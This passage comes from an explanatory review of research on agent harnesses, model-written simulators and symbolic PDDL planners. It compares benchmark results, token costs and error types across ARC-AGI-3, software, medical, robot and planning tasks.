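| Agent and effort | Score | Unfinished levels | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.3 | 5 | not given | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
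| Verification, maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

People needed 17,135 actions for the same levels. At maximum effort, the textual agent finished them all with 41% fewer, so this model did not need a simulator or a replay check to play the public games efficiently.

The checks still saved actions. At maximum effort, the verification agent took 2,353 fewer actions than the textual agent but used 73 million more weighted tokens, or about 31,000 for each action saved. At gpt-5.5's list price, that would be about 93 cents per action. The price could be several times higher in practice, because Rodionov's subscriptions reused cached input far more often than a trial on the paid API did. That might be worth paying to save a depot a truck journey, but not to save a move in a puzzle.

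Rodionov played each game only once per setting, so any single gap in these tables may be luck. In one game, the verification agent scored 4.8 with gpt-5.5 at extra-high effort, but 85.9 with the same model at lower effort. That one bad run lowered its 25-game average by about three points, more than its lead over the textual agent in that row. Still, the verification agent beat the textual agent in all six comparisons, including the two with gpt-5.6-sol. If the two were equally good, that would happen about one time in 64.

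The choice of games is a more serious limit. ARC-AGI-3's designers released all 25 publicly as an easier demonstration set and kept other games private to test whether an agent can generalise. Both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the public games, so their training may have included material about the games. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games and blocked web access, but a model might still recognise a game from its screen. Scores near 100 therefore show only that the public games have become too easy to separate these agents.

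### Structure that tells the agent what to try

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, found a larger benefit from structure on the same 25 games. Their agent extends the WorldCoder approach of writing a simulator and correcting it after wrong predictions. It also keeps written notes and a table of what happened each time it tried an action on a type of object in a given context.

The games have no randomness, so if the same entry in the table shows different results, the agent has overlooked something that matters. Each entry gets a priority of

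1 − m / (n + 1),

where n is the number of tries and m is how often the most common result occurred. Suppose the agent has clicked blue tiles four times, with one result twice and another twice. The priority is 0.6. A door that it has tried once gets 0.5, and a red block that moved in the same way nine times out of nine gets 0.1. The agent sees these priorities when it decides what to explore.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 78.4 and finished 20 of the 25 games. Without the table, it scored 58.2 and finished 12. Courtis and colleagues then looked at the nine games in which the two versions finished different numbers of levels. Each version's simulator reproduced nearly all the effects its agent had seen (99.9% with the table and 96.4% without it), but the agent with the table had seen 920 different effects and the other had seen 449. The table helped because it led the agent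 to try more things, and it made little difference to how well the agent modelled what it had seen.

With GPT-5.5 at high effort, Courtis and colleagues' system scored 84.3, against 58.9 for Rodionov's textual agent and 65.6 for the verification agent with the same model and effort. The gap to the textual agent is about as large as the gain from gpt-5.4 to gpt-5.5, so some kinds of structure can improve scores about as much as a new model generation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different harnesses and action limits. Courtis and colleagues report 0.5% for GPT-5.5 without their system, but that baseline overstates the structure's value, since an ordinary coding agent with written notes already reaches most of the system's score. With written notes alone, gpt-5.6-sol reached 92.3.

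### Which parts of a harness help

Games are a narrow test, but *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents. It began with a minimal harness that only lets the model run terminal commands, and added one part at a time. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which the agent can run a finished program and has to write its own version from scratch. The table gives the change in score on 200 tasks for the parts with the largest effects.

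| Added to the minimal harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| Dedicated tools to find, read and edit files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents made for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The helper agents are separate model runs that study the original program, compare its behaviour with the copy and review the result. General-purpose helpers for jobs such as software design lowered the score for both models, while a to-do list helped both a little. The full harness included the parts that lowered scores, so a version without them might score higher still.

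The useful parts of the harness mostly changed how the agents explored. In one task, the agent with the minimal harness ran the original program 133 times on small details, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. The agent with the full harness ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the agent with the minimal harness looked three times before it started writing and passed 62% of the tests, while the agent with the full harness looked 45 times and passed 75%.

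Hu and colleagues also compared the minimal harness with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness, across ten models. On bug repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank from about six points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 34.3 and the minimal harness 33.7. By contrast, on the two benchmarks with larger and more open tasks, only the stronger models gained reliably from OpenCode. Bug repairs usually involve a few functions and follow a familiar routine, which recent models may have practised in training. A whole program leaves far more for a harness to organise, but a weak model can't make use of the help. All ten models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the pattern might differ for reasoning models.

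In medical agents, whether explicit structure helps depends on the particular model. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five existing harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. No harness was best for every model. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, and the match between model and harness for another 12%. The rest was variation between runs.

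They then built their own harness and switched off one part at a time. These are the results for 24 browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial across several hospital websites, with the context limited to about 65,000 tokens:

| Switched off | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (share of tasks completed) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Summaries of old history | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| A plan shown on every turn | 0.00 | −0.18 |
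| A direct list of tools | 0.00 | −0.15 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the weaker of the two models on these tasks, completed some of them with the plan displayed but none without it. Its typical run fell from about 176 turns to 63 when the plan was removed, so the plan seems to have kept it working. Qwen3.6-35B did as well without the plan as with it.

Summaries, by contrast, mattered most to the stronger model. Without them, the history outgrew the limit in 67 of its 72 runs. Compression did harm in the software result, but Hu and colleagues gave their agents a budget of 350,000 tokens, and compression there probably threw away requirements that the agent still needed. Summaries are worth having when the agent would otherwise run out of space, which can happen however capable the model is. At their normal limits, the five existing harnesses summarised in only 2–5% of runs.

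A harness can also hinder a model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the list of tools with a search function, the models found the right tool but called it in a form that the harness rejected. On clinical calculation tasks, this happened to Qwen3.6-35B in 95 of 96 runs. Its score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens.

### Training the harness into the model

If structure only makes up for missing ability, training should be able to replace it. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, using travel planning and two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger model first rewrote the harness over several rounds, keeping the changes that helped. The researchers then fine-tuned each small model on its own best runs under the improved harness. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on 72 tasks not used in either step.

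| Harness | Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Untrained | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved | Untrained | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.259 | 0.454 |
| Improved | Fine-tuned | 0.359 | 0.449 |

Training made the improved harness unnecessary for the larger model, but the smaller model did best with both training and the harness. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise, so the larger model's three best scores count as tied.

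On a set of web tasks, the improved harness worked by showing the agent the last two pages instead of only the last one, and fine-tuning added nothing to that gain. The researchers conclude that training can replace a harness improvement that changes what the model writes, but not one that changes what it sees. At the depot, a model could learn from practice to check the truck before it leaves, but some program would still have to tell it where today's package is.

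### Does structure replace ability or save effort?

Supporters of the first view can cite these results as evidence that structure makes up for a lack of ability, as they would expect from Sutton's essay. GPT-5 needed no help with its shots, the stronger models needed less help with bug repairs, and gpt-5.6-sol finished the public ARC-AGI-3 games with written notes.

In Rodionov's tests, the benefit of structure did not shrink steadily as models improved, as it should have if that were the whole explanation. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the verification agent led the textual agent by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8, 2.3, 6.6 and 2.8 points. The last two leads are also large relative to the points still available. At extra-high effort, gpt-5.6-sol with written notes fell 7.7 points short of 100, and the checks removed 87% of that shortfall.

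The other reading is that structure still improves efficiency and reliability even when a model can do the task alone. There is good evidence for the efficiency gain, but it depends on the kind of structure. The shot rule in Battleship made GPT-5 cheaper to run because a program did work that the model would otherwise have done. The checks in ARC-AGI-3 tripled the token count because the model had to write, test and revise the simulator as well as play the game.

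ARC-AGI-3 is also close to the worst case for a model-written simulator. The agent plays each game once and carries nothing over to the next, so it has to write a new program for every game. Rodionov's token counts are therefore weak evidence about whether a depot that runs the same routes every day would save more tokens by using a simulator than it spent writing one.

There is less evidence that structure makes strong models more reliable. The verification agent left fewer levels unfinished than the textual agent in every setting where either left any, but it produced the worst single collapse that Rodionov describes. In Battleship, GPT-5 sank every ship in all 54 games with or without the rules, so the game was too easy to show whether the rules made it more reliable. To measure reliability in a strong model, researchers would have to run it many times on the same hard tasks, with and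 without the structure, and count the failures.

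## How much of a task can be written down in symbols?

A symbolic planner can use only the facts and actions in its files, so how much work it can take over from a language model depends on how much of the task someone can write down.

In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) measured this on simple household tasks, on vaguer ones and on a real robot. Their system, SCLPlan, tries the symbolic planner first at every step.

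### A planner that tries first

An engineer writes the domain file once, with the preconditions and effects of each action. The file can be incomplete, because a language model covers what it leaves out. SCLPlan then repeats four steps:

1. The language model turns the request into a PDDL goal. The program adds the current state, which comes from the simulator or from the robot's cameras.
2. The symbolic planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds one and every action works, the task counts as finished.
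3. If the planner finds no plan, or an action fails, the language model chooses the next action in a ReAct prompt.
4. The planner checks the preconditions of that action. If one is false, the planner looks for actions that would make it true, and the system carries those out first.

If the model decides to load the package in Paris while the truck is in London, a plain verifier would reject the action. SCLPlan instead treats "the truck is in Paris" as a subgoal, moves the truck there and then loads the package. If the planner can't make the action possible, the model has to choose again.

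Byrd and colleagues tested the system on 134 ALFWorld tasks, such as putting a clean bowl in the microwave. ALFWorld has ready-made actions for heating, cooling and cleaning. They then wrote 16 vaguer tasks for the simulator AI2-THOR, such as "Cook an egg" and "Rinse off the pan", and left those three actions out, so the agent had to work out that a pan gets clean under a running tap. The table shows the results with two language models.

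| | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Vague tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Vague tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the model alone | 35.1% | 61.9% | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Solved with precondition checks | 81.3% | 97.0% | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Solved with checks and full planning | 99.3% | 98.5% | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Planner found a full plan | 97.0% | 94.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Actions from full plans | 81.0% | 77.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
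| Actions that repaired a precondition | 0.2% | 1.3% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Actions the model chose | 18.8% | 21.3% | 63.5% | 64.6% |

(The last four rows describe the full system. One task in 16 is 6%, so the 0.4% and 1.6% can't be shares of tasks and presumably count planning attempts.)

In ALFWorld, GPT-4o gained almost all of its extra successes from the precondition checks, even though the planner handled most of the task. Full planning added only two more successes out of 134 tasks for GPT-4o, but it helped GPT-4o-mini much more.

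On the vague tasks, the planner almost never found a full plan, but it supplied about a third of the actions by repairing preconditions. The rules for single actions still applied to these tasks, since a robot has to reach a pan before it can pick it up. The file probably lacked a way to get from those actions to a cooked egg. So a file can describe a task's actions well but barely describe its goal, and the precondition checks depend only on the actions.

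Byrd and colleagues write that "one loses nothing by leveraging our hybrid approach", but with GPT-4o-mini, adding the planner reduced successes on the vague tasks from 11 to 10. A difference of one task could be chance, but the design can lose tasks when the model writes the wrong goal. For example, if the goal is for the egg to be in the pan, the planner achieves that and the system stops with the egg still raw.

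### Ten tasks on a real robot

SCLPlan also ran with GPT-4o on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and completed all ten tasks. The model with precondition checks completed seven, the model alone five, and the symbolic planner alone three. In the full system, the model chose 49% of the actions, repairs supplied 26% and full plans 25%.

These numbers are small, and each method seems to have been run only once on each task. The model with checks completed all five tasks that the model alone had failed, but failed three of the five that the model alone had completed. Better checks shouldn't cause those failures, so much of the difference is probably luck.

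The symbolic planner could put the bag and the apple in a red container, but it failed at "Pick up and set down both objects" and "Move to all objects one by one". A PDDL goal is a condition on the final state, and the room may look the same after the robot has picked up an object and set it down again. An engineer can get around this by adding a fact such as `(has-been-lifted ?x)`, which the lifting action makes true, but has to think of it before the request arrives.

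### Tokens per completed task

For a test of consistency, Byrd and colleagues ran ten of the ALFWorld tasks ten times each. Dividing the average tokens per run by the success rate gives the cost per completed task in tokens:

| Model | Model alone | With precondition checks | With checks and full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1,427,000 | 231,000 | 82,000 |
| Llama 8B | 690,000 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
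| Llama 70B | 75,000 | 31,000 | 11,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79,000 | 16,000 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 38,500 | 16,500 | 3,800 |

With GPT-4o, the full system used a sixth as many tokens per run as the model alone and succeeded every time instead of 60% of the time, so it used a tenth as many tokens per completed task. Llama 8B with the planner used less than half as many tokens per completed task as GPT-4o without it. The largest figures are rough because Llama 3B alone succeeded in only 3% of runs and may never solve some of the tasks, however many times it is run.

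The table also leaves out the cost of an engineer's time to write the domain file. Suppose that cost is $400 and tokens cost $5 per million. With GPT-4o, the planner saves about 17 cents per completed task, so the file pays for itself after about 2,300 tasks. It pays for itself much sooner if a failed task wastes a truck journey.

Token use also became easier to predict. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 33,900 tokens per run, with a standard deviation of 16,200 between runs of the same task. With the planner, it averaged 1,700, with a standard deviation of 100. But the success of the two smallest models became less predictable, because without the planner they failed nearly every time.

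All of these models date from 2024, and nobody has shown that the gaps persist with current ones. In tests by Piatrashyn and colleagues, GPT-5.2 working alone finished 78.3% of ALFWorld tasks. That is above GPT-4o's 62% here but well below 98%, though the prompts differed. The checks would help a newer model less if it made fewer impossible choices. In ALFWorld, 23% of GPT-4o's choices were impossible when it worked with the checks alone.

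### Can a model write the task file?

In SCLPlan, as in LLM+P, a person writes the rules and the model translates only the request. The resulting file is valid if a parser accepts it, but it is correct only if it describes the task the user had in mind.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites older results on Planetarium, a benchmark of planning tasks in English. More than 96% of the files the models wrote were valid PDDL, but only 25% to 34% were correct. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks in three classical domains. Each model received the domain file and had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner, the validator VAL and a language model acting as critic. A program then compared the final file with the correct one, ignoring differences in names.

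| Model | Worked example in the prompt | Planner found a plan | File was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

For the best models, translating a clear description of a classical task into PDDL is close to a solved problem. But most of the descriptions tested were formal and already close to PDDL, unlike most customer emails. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96%. The remaining mistakes came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain file couldn't express.

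Tasks with numbers and durations look harder. On 60 of them, 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed every available check, but only 7% matched the reference file. For Opus 4.7, 93% passed and 25% matched. The match rates understate how many files were right, because a correct file can encode the task differently from the reference. But some of the mismatches were real errors, such as a missing or wrong instruction about what to minimise. If a depot asks for the least fuel and the file minimises time, the planner can return a valid plan that burns more fuel than necessary.

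The critic was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It had rejected eight of the 17 faithful files and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones. Repair guided by a critic like this can make files worse. In one set of domains, GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference 67% of the time, while its repaired files matched 57% of the time.

How a task is presented to the model also matters. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) had models plan how to make a molecule from simpler ones. When the models translated directly into PDDL from SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, none of the files they wrote led to a solution. When they translated in stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every task.

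### Can a model write the rules?

The domain file is harder, because the model has to invent the vocabulary as well as use it. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), an agent received a plain description of a planning problem with the names of the actions, and had to write both files. A planner then produced a plan, and a simulator that the agent never saw executed it. The 106 test problems came from four domains, including the Towers of Hanoi. The outcomes for six open models were:

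| Model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan was wrong | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The plans in the third column are the dangerous ones, because nothing in the planner's output distinguishes them from good plans. When Gemma's files led to a plan, the plan was wrong about a third of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the six models, it was wrong 9% of the time.

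DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems when it wrote the plans itself, compared with 89.6% when it used PDDL. The PDDL agent read about 70 times as many tokens, partly because it rewrote the domain file for every problem instead of reusing it. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while the PDDL agent solved the largest problem.

Many of the agent's errors were missing preconditions. In one domain, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and the models often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. A second model call checked each plan, without seeing the PDDL, for steps that made no physical sense. Without this check, the agent solved 40% of the ring problems instead of 93%.

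*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the domain file. Its system takes short descriptions of the actions, checks each action as the model writes it, then runs planners on one sample problem and sends any failure back to the model. Across ten competition domains, files from a single request to DeepSeek V4 Flash led to plans for 53% of the test problems, and the full system raised this to 95%. With GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 71% to 93%. Without the full system, asking the models to reason step by step reached 86% with DeepSeek and 84% with GPT-5-mini.

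The hardest domain was Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails. Its correct file has 109 preconditions and effects, several times as many as in the simpler domains. GPT-5-mini's files contained over 90% of them but led to plans for only a third of the problems. Files from the five other methods led to none. A nearly complete file can still be useless if it omits an effect that every cocktail needs.

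### A valid file for the wrong task

Liu, Kong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the planner found a plan using the file the model wrote, but mistakes in that file can make plans easier to find. Suppose the file doesn't require the package to be in the truck, or the truck to be in the destination city, before the package is unloaded. The planner can then "unload" the package in London while it is still in Paris, so the delivery takes one step. The file parses, the planner finds a plan, and VAL accepts it because VAL checks the plan against the same file.

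Different errors in the truck file show up in different ways:

| Error | What happens | Visible before the truck leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving doesn't record the truck's new city | The truck is nowhere after a drive, so no plan exists | Yes |
| Loading requires a fact that nothing makes true | No delivery is possible | Yes |
| Loading doesn't require the truck to be in the same city | The truck loads packages from a distance | No |
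| Loading doesn't delete the package's old position | One package can meet a goal for two cities | No |

The first two errors stop the planner and lead to a repair. The others only make the task easier, so they don't lead to a repair in a loop that stops once the planner finds a plan. In the Sokoban experiments of *SokoBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini likewise wrote some files that had correct syntax but described a different puzzle, perhaps because it misjudged the size of the map.

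Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, tested for both kinds of error by exchanging plans between the true file and the model's file. They took a set P of plans made with the true file and a set P′ of plans made with the model's file, and computed

½ × (share of P that works in the model's file + share of P′ that works in the true file).

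If the model's file lets a truck load cargo from another city, every plan from the true file still works in it, so the first share is 1. If only four in ten of the model's plans work in the true file, the second share is 0.4 and the score, the average of the two, is 0.7. A low first share means the model's rules are too strict, and a low second share means they are too loose. With feedback from plans known to work, GPT-5-mini wrote a correct file at least once for every domain tested, but this doesn't show how reliably it does so.

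This test needs the true file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that the problem is circular, because proving a formal description correct requires another one that is already correct. A new depot doesn't have one, but it may have a log of trips that worked and trips that failed. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) studied how to repair a description from such logs in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, using 12 competition domains with preconditions and effects added or removed at random.

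An older symbolic method looks for the smallest set of edits that makes all the good plans work and all the bad ones fail. Its repairs pass every test by design, but its edits matched the true corrections poorly (an F1 of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). The best language model, GLM 5.2, read only the faulty file and guessed what each action should do from its name. Its edits had an F1 of 0.87, but the repaired files passed only 82% of the tests, and 6% in one domain. Neither method is good enough alone. A few example plans can fit several possible rules, so the symbolic method can't determine which is the real one, and the language model may guess the real rule but miss another error.

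Models are improving quickly at this. With default settings, the best open model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85, although some models may have memorized these public domains during training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having the model rank the plausible edits and a symbolic program enforce the tests, but they haven't built such a system yet.

### Tasks that resist symbols

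A symbolic description can have gaps even when its rules are right. PDDL treats any fact missing from the file as false, but in a house or a depot a missing fact may just be unknown. If nobody has checked whether the north gate is open, the file won't list it as open, and the planner will treat it as shut.

One answer is to write down only the part of the world that the agent has seen. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes PDDL files for the rooms seen so far, sets a nearby goal, such as entering an unexplored room, and adds to the files after each move. With o3-mini, this method solved 38% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 5% when the model chose the actions directly. The model has to keep the files up to date, though. In the coin puzzles of Huang, Cao and colleagues, some files still had the agent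 in a room it had already left.

Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, keeps two lists instead, one of observed facts and one of guesses. The system uses guesses to discard unpromising plans, but it carries out a plan only if observed facts, or facts that follow from them, support every precondition. If each check of a fact has some chance of giving a wrong answer, the plan is possible with a probability of at least

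1 − (the sum of those chances).

If five checks are each wrong 1% of the time, all five are right at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover preconditions that nobody wrote down.

Vague goals are also hard to write in symbols. "Cook the egg" has many acceptable endings, and Byrd and colleagues wrote only 16 tasks because they had to judge every attempt by hand. If people can't list the acceptable endings for a test, they can't put them into a goal file either.

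Other people's behavior is even harder to write down in symbols. One of the robot's ten tasks was to put a blue bag next to a traffic cone, and it was told that a person nearby knew something about the bag. When the robot asked, the person offered to hand over the bag in exchange for something to drink. The symbolic planner failed this task, but all three versions that used GPT-4o completed it, including the one without any checks.

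An engineer can give the speaking action two possible effects, that the person agrees or refuses. But a person can also answer with a condition that involves things the file doesn't define. A depot has the same problem when a customer accepts a late delivery only if the driver takes away an old fridge. Nobody would have put the fridge in the file beforehand, but once the customer mentions it, a planner can add it to the route as an ordinary pickup.
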